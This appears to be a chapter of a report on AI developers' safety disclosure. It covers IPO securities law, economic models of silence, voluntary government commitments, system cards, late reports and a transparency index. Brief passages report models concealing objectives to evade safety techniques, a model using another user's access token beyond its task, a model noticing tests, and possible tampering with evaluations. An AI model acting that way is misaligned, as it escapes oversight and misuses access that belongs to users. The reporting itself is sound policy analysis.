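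Lack of time is a weak excuse when the company set the deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Companies often time their launches in response to competitors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that Anthropic was thinking of launching a model to counter OpenAI's momentum, days after Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown. A company that brings a launch forward for commercial reasons chooses to leave less time for its safety report. Even when time is short, it can give raw logs and unfinished drafts to an evaluator, who does not need polished prose.

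### What securities law forbids and requires

A company holding an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The registration statement, Form S-1, contains the prospectus, and the law is meant to make investors rely on that document instead of publicity. Gibson Dunn's *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a company may not make written offers until a prospectus with a price range is on file, and may not sell shares until the SEC declares the registration statement effective. The SEC interprets "offer" so broadly that statements about the growth of the company or its industry may count. A premature offer, which lawyers call "gun-jumping", can make the company strictly liable for poorly vetted remarks, and the SEC can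 impose a "cooling off" period.

The period when these restrictions apply is called the quiet period. According to the SEC's investor page *Quiet Period*, the securities laws do not define the term, but it covers at least the time from the filing until the SEC declares the registration effective. The restrictions never required total silence. On an archived 2004 page, also called *Quiet Period*, the SEC said it had encouraged companies to continue their normal announcements.

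Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how a company speaks under these rules. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. It said that it had not yet set a price or number of shares and that the announcement was not an offer. Financial Samurai's *The IPO Quiet Period Explained*, a blog post by an investor with a stake in Anthropic, notes that the company disclosed in August that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, but gave no forecast and did not mention the offering. Since 2019 the SEC has allowed companies of every size to sound out large investors in private before filing publicly, so the post overstates the rule when it says that a company may make no offers at all before then. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, citing CNBC, describes meetings in San Francisco at which Anthropic's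 chief financial officer took investors' questions before the prospectus was public. A few wealthy institutions could therefore question the company before the public could.

The quiet period is a sound reason to withhold revenue forecasts, valuations and optimistic statements about the market from the general public. It does not cover a failed safety test, because disclosing one is unlikely to raise demand for the shares. It also does not restrict confidential reports to a safety regulator, because those are not offers to an investor. Warnings are harder to classify because they also imply that the products are powerful, so a cautious lawyer could cut them in good faith.

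In practice, Amodei published the September essay while the offering was pending and kept speaking publicly after trading began. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that on the first day of trading, Amodei told CNBC that AI companies could now drive at 200 miles an hour and should perhaps "only drive at 90". His second essay appeared within 25 days of the listing, a period that Financial Samurai counts as part of the quiet period. Developers that cite an IPO as the reason for their silence about danger therefore need to explain why Anthropic was able to speak during its own.

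A remark made before an IPO can even lead to more disclosure. According to The Information, a technology news site, Google's lawyers and bankers panicked in 2004 when *Playboy* published an interview with the founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google responded by adding the text of the interview to its prospectus.

Securities law also forces companies to speak, because a prospectus must discuss the material "risk factors" that make the investment speculative or risky. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) suggested how lawyers might describe the end of civilisation to investors. Anthropic's risk factors appeared on 26 October. By Ortutay's count, they filled 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with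 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it operate with great autonomy. It acknowledged that some of its staff share this concern and warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in the training of its successors. Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". A catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

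Much of the filing's risk language is weak evidence about how dangerous the models are. Lawyers list every conceivable risk because a warning helps to defend the company if the risk happens, and the SEC does not ask for probabilities. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan, which is more informative than "could". Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, making Anthropic sound like a normal company. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei had asked the industry to slow that process down in September. If Mowshowitz is right, investors learned in October how much money depends on it.

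The statements about the present deserve more weight than those about what could happen. Anyone who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to mislead. In 2021, a federal appeals court also let investors proceed with claims that Google's parent, Alphabet, had described security risks as hypothetical after discovering an actual flaw. When Anthropic wrote that its models had already become better at evading safety techniques, it was making a factual claim that could cost it money if false.

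The law is more lenient about silence after the IPO. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that an omission breaks the main rule against misleading investors only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A developer that often talks about its safety work therefore runs a greater legal risk by omitting a bad result than one that rarely mentions safety.

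### When silence counts as bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that an audience can sometimes infer the worst from a company's silence, whatever reason the company gives. Suppose every developer has a safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer model. Outsiders know that each company has a score but not what it is. Each company wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, and it can only publish its true score or say nothing. Outsiders treat each silent company as if it had the average score of all the silent ones.

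If everyone stays silent, that average is 50. A company with a score of 80 gains 30 points of reputation by publishing, and every company above 50 gains something. Once they have all published, the silent companies lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so those above 25 also gain by publishing. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without any law requiring disclosure, as long as companies cannot lie.

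Publication usually costs something, and a cost stops the process early. Let it cost the equivalent of 10 points of reputation, and let *t* be the score at which a company is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it ends up with *t* − 10. If it stays silent, outsiders assign it the average of all scores between 0 and *t*, which is *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives

*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

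When publishing costs 10, companies below 20 stay silent, and their average is 10. More generally, if publishing costs *c*, companies below 2*c* stay silent. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes, so readers learn nothing from silence.

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered companies that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose that half of them never ran the test and cannot prove it. Take 100 untested companies and 100 tested ones, with the scores again spread evenly and publication free. The untested companies would have averaged 50 had they run the test, which adds up to 5,000 points. If tested companies hide every score below *t*, there are *t* of them in hiding, with an average of *t*/2 and a total of *t*²/2. The average for all silent companies is therefore (5,000 + *t*²/2) / (100 + *t*). A tested company at the threshold is indifferent when this average equals its own score:

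5,000 + *t*²/2 = 100*t* + *t*², or *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0.

The positive solution is *t* = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41. Tested companies with scores below 41 can now stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from untested companies. Of the roughly 141 silent companies, only 41 are concealing a score, so an outsider who accused one of doing so would be wrong about seven times in ten. Because the silent group includes these low scorers, outsiders rate untested companies at 41 instead of 50. If only a tenth of all companies were untested, the threshold would drop to about 24.

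### Whether people draw the right inference

The theory assumes that the audience is suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with pairs of people in a laboratory. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more when their guesses were accurate, and senders earned more when the guesses were high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

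Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, so the process began but did not finish. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. For example, if only senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, and do so equally often, the right guess is 1.5. If a receiver guesses 2.5, a sender with a 2 does better by staying silent.

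The economist Alan Mathios found a similar pattern in American supermarkets. Before nutrition labels became mandatory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressings put the fat content on the bottle, while makers of the fattiest dressings often did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell after the labels became mandatory, which suggests that many shoppers had not taken a missing label as a sign of high fat.

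Regulators and journalists are probably more suspicious than shoppers or participants in laboratory experiments. But they rarely get the feedback that would teach them how suspicious to be, because a result that a developer hides may never become public.

### How far the argument applies to AI developers

None of these economists was writing about AI, so applying their work to frontier developers goes beyond what they showed. The assumption that most clearly doesn't fit is that outsiders know the information exists. They seldom know which tests a developer has run, so Dye's version fits better than the original. For example, any company could leave METR's pilot without saying so. Outsiders can infer much more when a developer reported a test in its last system card and omits it from the next one, because they know the company can run the test and a lack of results is a weak explanation for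 the omission.

Dye also assumed that chance determines whether a company has information, but developers choose whether to test. If a company can hide bad scores, testing privately cannot damage its reputation. But if a law makes it publish every result, or a court treats knowledge of a danger as evidence of fault, the company may prefer not to test. A rule that requires companies to disclose results but not to run tests could therefore leave everyone knowing less.

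Unravelling also needs a scale that everyone reads the same way. Developers design many of their own tests, so even a company that cannot lie about a score can pick a test that makes it look good. A high score for hacking alarms a regulator but may attract a customer who wants a capable security tool, so silence about it could reassure the regulator and disappoint the customer. Unravelling also works only if silence hurts the company. A developer whose customers care mainly about performance can stay silent on safety and lose very little business, even if all of them suspect the worst.

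How much a company loses by disclosing a result also varies, so its reasons for withholding information matter. A developer facing a large lawsuit might lose 40 points by disclosing, which would keep it silent at any score below 80, and outsiders should not conclude from its silence that its models are unusually dangerous. A secure channel to an evaluator might reduce the loss to 2 points, and only companies scoring below 4 would then refuse to use it. Refusing to tell the public is therefore weak evidence of a bad result, and much weaker than refusing a trustworthy evaluator who has agreed to the company's reasonable conditions.

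Companies can also make their silence uninformative by applying it consistently. If a developer never comments on unreleased models, its refusal to discuss a particular one reveals nothing about that model. But if a developer usually denies false reports, its refusal to comment on a report gives readers reason to believe it.

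## Promises to publish, and the safety reports that come with new models

A missing safety report is most revealing when the developer had promised to publish one. Frontier developers have made such promises to several governments since 2023. These promises are worded so loosely that a company can publish a report weeks late, or publish no report for a model, and still claim to have kept its promise.

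### From model cards to system cards

In January 2019 Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that anyone releasing a trained model should include a short document describing its purpose, the data used to test it and its performance for different groups of people. One example was a program that detects smiles in photographs. When it labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong far more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer who saw only its average performance would not have known this.

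That kind of card suits a model with one job. A language model can be used for almost any task, and its developer adds filters and instructions that change how it behaves. OpenAI therefore began to publish system cards, which cover the safeguards as well as the model. It published one for the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and a 60-page one for GPT-4 in March 2023. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI showed how an early version and the released version answered dangerous requests. It also described a test, by the group that became METR, of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources, and admitted that the testers never had the final version. Companies now use the two names loosely, and Google's model cards serve much the same purpose as the system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic.

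### What companies have promised governments

The custom became a promise on 21 July 2023, when President Biden announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds the announcement as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), commits companies to publishing a report for "all new significant model public releases within scope".

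The promise does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use, because that is not a public release, and nobody defined "significant". The companies promised to publish their results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so was responsible, which each would judge for itself. They also set no deadline, so a report that appears three weeks after the launch does not clearly break the promise. The first commitment has a similar gap. In the original July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised a detailed programme of red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on their own models, but only for "major public releases of new models within scope".

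Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the scope of the commitments changed within two months. In July they covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to publish a report. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Under either version, a cheaper or faster model is exempt if it is less powerful than the company's best.

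Wang and colleagues also tested how well companies had kept these promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score on public reporting was 64 percent. Anthropic scored 100 percent, Google 86 and Apple 14, while OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each scored 71. Every company reported what its models could do, which customers want to know anyway. OpenAI lost points only on limitations and appropriate uses. The researchers gave companies credit for publishing relevant information but did not check whether it was true.

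The scoring also gave some evidence that the commitments are vague. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 75.6 percent of the answers, compared with about half expected by chance. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a broader set of promises. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They also affirmed the practice of publicly reporting capabilities and limitations, again without a deadline. They promised "public transparency" on the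 rest of their safety work, unless it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company decides for itself whether this exception applies, but it should still share the details it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government.

The pact that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House at the end of September 2026 mostly covers the companies' internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes independent evaluations and a board-level committee that would review progress reports, but no duty to publish those reports. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that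 the president's AI task force has since given companies until 31 December 2026 to have safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to have internal controls and review committees. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines.

LaCasse also reports that several of the same companies signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, after talks that began with an invitation from King Charles III. Their promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" is too general for anyone to show that a company has broken it.

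The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, also includes promises to publish. The fullest text is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers commit "to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. A standard format would be an improvement, because readers can rarely compare one company's tests with another's. But the signatories set no date for it, and they did not settle who decides what is sensitive, or when and to whom developers must disclose. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company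 that keeps evaluators out today could argue that the second condition lets it continue. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, adds that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

Official copies of the Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The Dutch copy and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the signatories' urgent aims, but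 it is missing from the Canadian copy.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. xAI is not listed as either a signatory or a non-signatory. Google, Meta and xAI all drew complaints in 2025 about late or missing reports, so the new promise does not bind three of the developers whose conduct made such a promise seem necessary.

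### What a reader can check in a system card

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 with the model on 5 February 2026. The card begins with how Anthropic trained the model and decided to release it. Anthropic lists the kinds of training data, such as public web pages, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and text from other models. It does not give the model's size or the computing power it used, and readers can check almost none of this account for themselves.

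The section on capabilities is the easiest to check. It consists largely of scores on coding, reasoning and computer-use tests. Many of these tests are public, and anyone who pays for access to the model can rerun them. The organisers of some tests, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, also run models themselves. Scores depend on how long a model has to think and which tools it can use, so a different score does not necessarily mean the company misreported its own.

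On safeguards, Anthropic reports how often the model refused harmful requests, how often it wrongly refused harmless ones, and how well it resisted prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Readers can try their own attacks and may find a failure, but they cannot confirm the overall rates because Anthropic keeps many of its test questions private. It has a fair reason, since a later model trained on the questions could pass without being any safer.

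For the alignment assessment, Anthropic had other AI models hold many staged conversations with Opus 4.6 and looked for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Its staff had also seen the model overstep in ordinary work. In one case it found another user's access token and used it to finish its task. Readers cannot tell how many similar cases Anthropic left out. Apollo Research tested an early version and concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The report also discusses the model's possible welfare, based partly on interviews with the model. Outsiders can repeat the interviews, but nobody yet knows how to tell whether the answers are true.

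Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 ends with the tests that its safety framework requires, on biological and other weapons, hacking, and the automation of AI research. The model did so well on some of these tests that they were no longer informative. To judge whether it could do the job of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model, and outsiders can't put the same questions to them. Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the tests. If the model had been misaligned, it could have tampered with those tests.

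Anthropic's claims about what the model does well are therefore much easier for a reader to check than its claims that the model is not dangerous.

### How system cards differ from frameworks and risk reports

In the earlier example of a model that can break into well-defended networks, the developer's safety framework would already name that ability as a threshold and list the safeguards it triggers. The system card would report the test result when the model went on sale in September. A risk report would also cover the months before the sale, because it considers all of a developer's important models together, including those used only inside the company. It uses the tests, safeguards and monitoring to support a conclusion about how likely a disaster is.

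Risk reports are the newest of the three, and readers need to judge them differently. A system card can be accurate in every number and still support a bad conclusion, for example if the company assumes that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent but has never tested the monitoring. In a risk report, the company writes that assumption down, so an outsider such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic's, can challenge it. Frameworks are easy to read but hard to enforce, because the company that writes the thresholds usually also decides whether a model has crossed them.

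Length is only a rough guide to how informative these documents are, though people often use it to compare them. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about six pages long, while Anthropic's May 2025 card for its Claude 4 models was 120. Much of that gap reflected a real difference in substance, since the Google card said very little about dangerous capabilities. But starting with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google put those results in a separate report on its safety framework, so the model card's page count excludes them. Anthropic's page count includes transcripts, benchmark charts and the welfare interviews, which add little information about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's short admission in 2023 that outside testers never had the final GPT-4 was more useful than many pages of scores. Readers with limited time can also miss an awkward result in a long report.

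### Late and missing reports

The four best-known disputes all began between April and July 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and within days opened it to all Gemini app users, including those who paid nothing. It published a six-page model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had been through rigorous safety checks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the documents as significantly delayed.

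Google can point out that the Seoul text contains no deadline. But the parliamentarians have the stronger argument about its purpose, because people need to know a model's limitations while they are using it, and an experiment open to every user of a popular app is hard to distinguish from a launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, it published some safety results on a new web page and argued that the model was no more intelligent than o3, which already had a card. This is the strongest defence in the four cases, because the White House commitments exempt models weaker than a company's best. The case also shows a flaw in the exemption, since a cheap model slightly behind the frontier may end up in more products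 than an expensive frontier model, and the company decides which of its models count as frontier models.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained publicly, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless, though he conceded that the other companies' practices had problems too. Both critics worked for competitors, but anyone could verify that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The results appeared in a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI had not signed the 2023 White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones.

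Meta released the first Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 with a model card that described its safety work in general terms. For Llama 3, it had also published a technical paper of more than 90 pages. Meta did not explain at the launch why Llama 4 had no such paper, and Stanford HAI still listed it as missing in December. Meta let people download the models' weights, so researchers could run their own safety tests. This only partly made up for the missing paper, because researchers could not work out from the weights what Meta had trained the models on or which of Meta's tests the models had failed.

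Google's fuller documents and xAI's first document both came out after public complaints. Outsiders cannot tell whether either company would have published at the same time without the complaints.

### What developers publish now

Under California's law, in force since January 2026, a gap in safety reporting like the one after Grok 4's release could lead to a penalty. Developers still vary in how much they publish beyond the legal minimum.

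OpenAI usually publishes a system card when it launches a major model and a shorter addendum for a variant. Anthropic's cards are among the longest, and it also publishes risk reports. Google spreads its results over several documents, which suits specialists, but other readers can easily miss something. xAI has published its cards more promptly since Grok 4, and a short card for Grok 4.1 came out with the model in November 2025. Meta also took part in METR's pilot, so its public documents give an incomplete picture.

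Chinese developers tend to publish more about how they built a model than about its dangers. DeepSeek lets people download its models' weights, and its technical reports describe training methods in detail that OpenAI and Anthropic would treat as trade secrets. It has published much less on whether its models could help someone make a weapon or escape human control. DeepSeek added material on safety to its paper on the R1 model after comments from referees at *Nature*, which published the paper in September 2025. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but AGORA's copy of the commitments does not list DeepSeek or Alibaba among the original signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the bottom half of Stanford HAI's 2025 transparency ranking, but so are xAI and Meta, so nationality explains only part of the difference.

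### Promises that companies rewrite

Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that left out this commitment. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if it believed that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

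Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that stopped alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic's other reasons were that the science of testing was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not turned the policy into law as the company had hoped, and that no company could achieve the strongest security measures alone.

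Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise in small steps without any single moment setting off an alarm. Other critics replied that a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do matters only when rivals continue. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise, and recruits and customers gave it credit for the promise for two and a half years before the company withdrew it. Anthropic's best answer is that keeping a promise it no longer believed in would have misled people more than dropping it openly.

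Anthropic had also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. It probably did not break that promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and, according to AGORA's copy of the commitments, can let its approach "evolve" as long as it explains the changes publicly. A signatory can therefore loosen its most serious promise by publishing an explanation.

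Other developers had already given themselves similar flexibility. In April 2025 OpenAI added a passage to its framework saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. The third version of Anthropic's policy moved the company closer to the position OpenAI already held.

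A company can amend its own promise, but it cannot repeal a norm by editing its policy, because a norm exists when members of a group expect one another to follow a rule and criticise those who do not. Publishing a safety report with a major model is a norm in this sense. Researchers, legislators and competitors all noticed when Google and xAI were late, and both companies eventually published. The promise to pause unilaterally was weaker as a norm. It could have cost far more to keep, and Anthropic's rivals had not made it in the same strict form, so little of the norm remained once Anthropic withdrew.

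A notice period would make such promises harder to abandon. If Anthropic had bound itself to announce any weakening of its policy six months in advance, the old commitment would have applied until late August 2026, and outsiders would have had time to object before the change took effect. Anthropic delayed a training run in November though no promise required it to, but nobody outside the company could have relied on that delay until Anthropic announced it.

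## Measuring how much companies disclose

A safety report's length is a poor measure of how informative it is, so researchers have tried to compare companies by asking them all the same questions. The main attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published in 2023, 2024 and December 2025. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and they include all frontier models. The average score in the December 2025 edition, which is still the latest, was 17 points lower than the year before, mostly because the researchers changed which companies they scored. Stanford announced that transparency was declining.

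### How the researchers award points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power, energy and money. Thirty concern the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 36 concern what happens once people are using it, such as how the developer enforces its rules and whether it publishes a policy on whistleblowers. Each indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. Each is worth one point, so disclosing the water used to train a model counts as much as disclosing tests for dangerous abilities.

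In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on their most important model. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not submit reports, so the researchers wrote them from public documents, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined and received no score. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business serving other businesses, and another said its team was too busy.

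Two researchers independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores, even if it had not written its own report, and had a week to start replying. It could correct the researchers or disclose more. The average score rose by almost 10 points at this stage.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes the index's scored reports, so readers can see why a company won or lost a point. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* covers o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025. To earn the point for risk thresholds, a developer must explain which harmful outcomes it scores, roughly how, and what would make it block, delay or change a release. OpenAI cited its safety framework, which sets levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and received the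 point.

OpenAI did worse on the indicator for outside testing before release. It named METR, Apollo Research, the security company Pattern Labs and the American and British government testers, but it received no point because the rule also requires companies to disclose the terms of the testing, such as who controls publication of the results, and any payments between the parties. OpenAI disclosed neither. Under the same rule, a company that states that no outsider tested its model receives the point, so OpenAI would have scored higher if it had used no outside testers and said so. The rule makes sense for an index of disclosure but not for a safety rating, and readers often confuse the two.

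### Who scored well in December 2025

Companies averaged 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, scored in the middle: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Microsoft, the sixth member, declined to take part.

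Six companies have appeared in all three editions. In 2023, Meta ranked first among them and OpenAI second. Meta now ranks last and OpenAI second to last. Over the same period, AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 66 and Amazon's from 12 to 39.

Readers interested in dangerous models will learn more from the scores on each group of indicators than from the totals. Writer's total was twice OpenAI's, mostly because Writer disclosed all its figures on computing power and much about its data, while OpenAI disclosed almost nothing on either. On the five risk indicators, however, OpenAI scored three points and Writer two. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so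 readers cannot tell how much of a high test score came from memorising the answers.

### How much of the decline was real

The companies in the index changed between the two editions. Nine appeared in both, and in 2025 those nine averaged 49. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all scored for the first time, averaged under 22 and pulled the overall figure down to 41. The nine had averaged about 55 in 2024, slightly below the overall average of 58, because the five companies that later left the index had scored better. The 17-point fall therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

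- 8.5 points from the four newcomers
- 3 points from the five departures
- 5 to 6 points from lower scores among the nine companies present in both years

About two-thirds of the decline thus does not reflect any company becoming more secretive. The remaining third is also hard to interpret because the indicators changed, so a company that published the same information in both years could easily have lost points. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, added 55 new ones and altered the other 36, often to make them stricter. A developer could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

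The average also doesn't show how much individual companies' scores rose or fell. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37 and Meta 29. Mistral's score fell partly because anyone could download its flagship model in 2024 but not its flagship in 2025. Mistral and Anthropic also wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores somewhat.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions the new criteria in its announcement, but the headline does not account for them. Answers to questions that stayed the same are better evidence of decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had once reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, not the number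 of chips. So some well-known developers became more secretive about how they build their models, but the 17-point fall is much larger than the real change across the industry.

### Why the largest developers sit in the middle

The Forum's members have similar total scores, and they also match on many individual indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

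The pattern of points fits this explanation. Forum members did considerably worse than the other companies on data and computing power, and slightly better on the indicators about use, many of which require written policies that a company with a large legal department can easily produce. Disclosing training data could help the authors and publishers who are suing developers over copyright. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal its methods to competitors. But xAI tied for last, so evidently not every large developer is worried about embarrassment.

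Pressure from customers may explain the scores better than embarrassment does. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged under 23. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask whether the training data was pirated. IBM appeals to this worry in its advertising. If so, IBM is open because openness helps it sell, and its score is weak evidence of public spirit. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39, so customers cannot be the whole explanation.

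The highest-scoring companies may also have less to lose by disclosing. IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million. Frontier developers spend far more on a model and have more to lose if a competitor copies it. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of the models thought to have used the most computing power were the least open about it. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly every question, but a frontier developer might give up more by doing so.

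### How other scorecards rate the same companies

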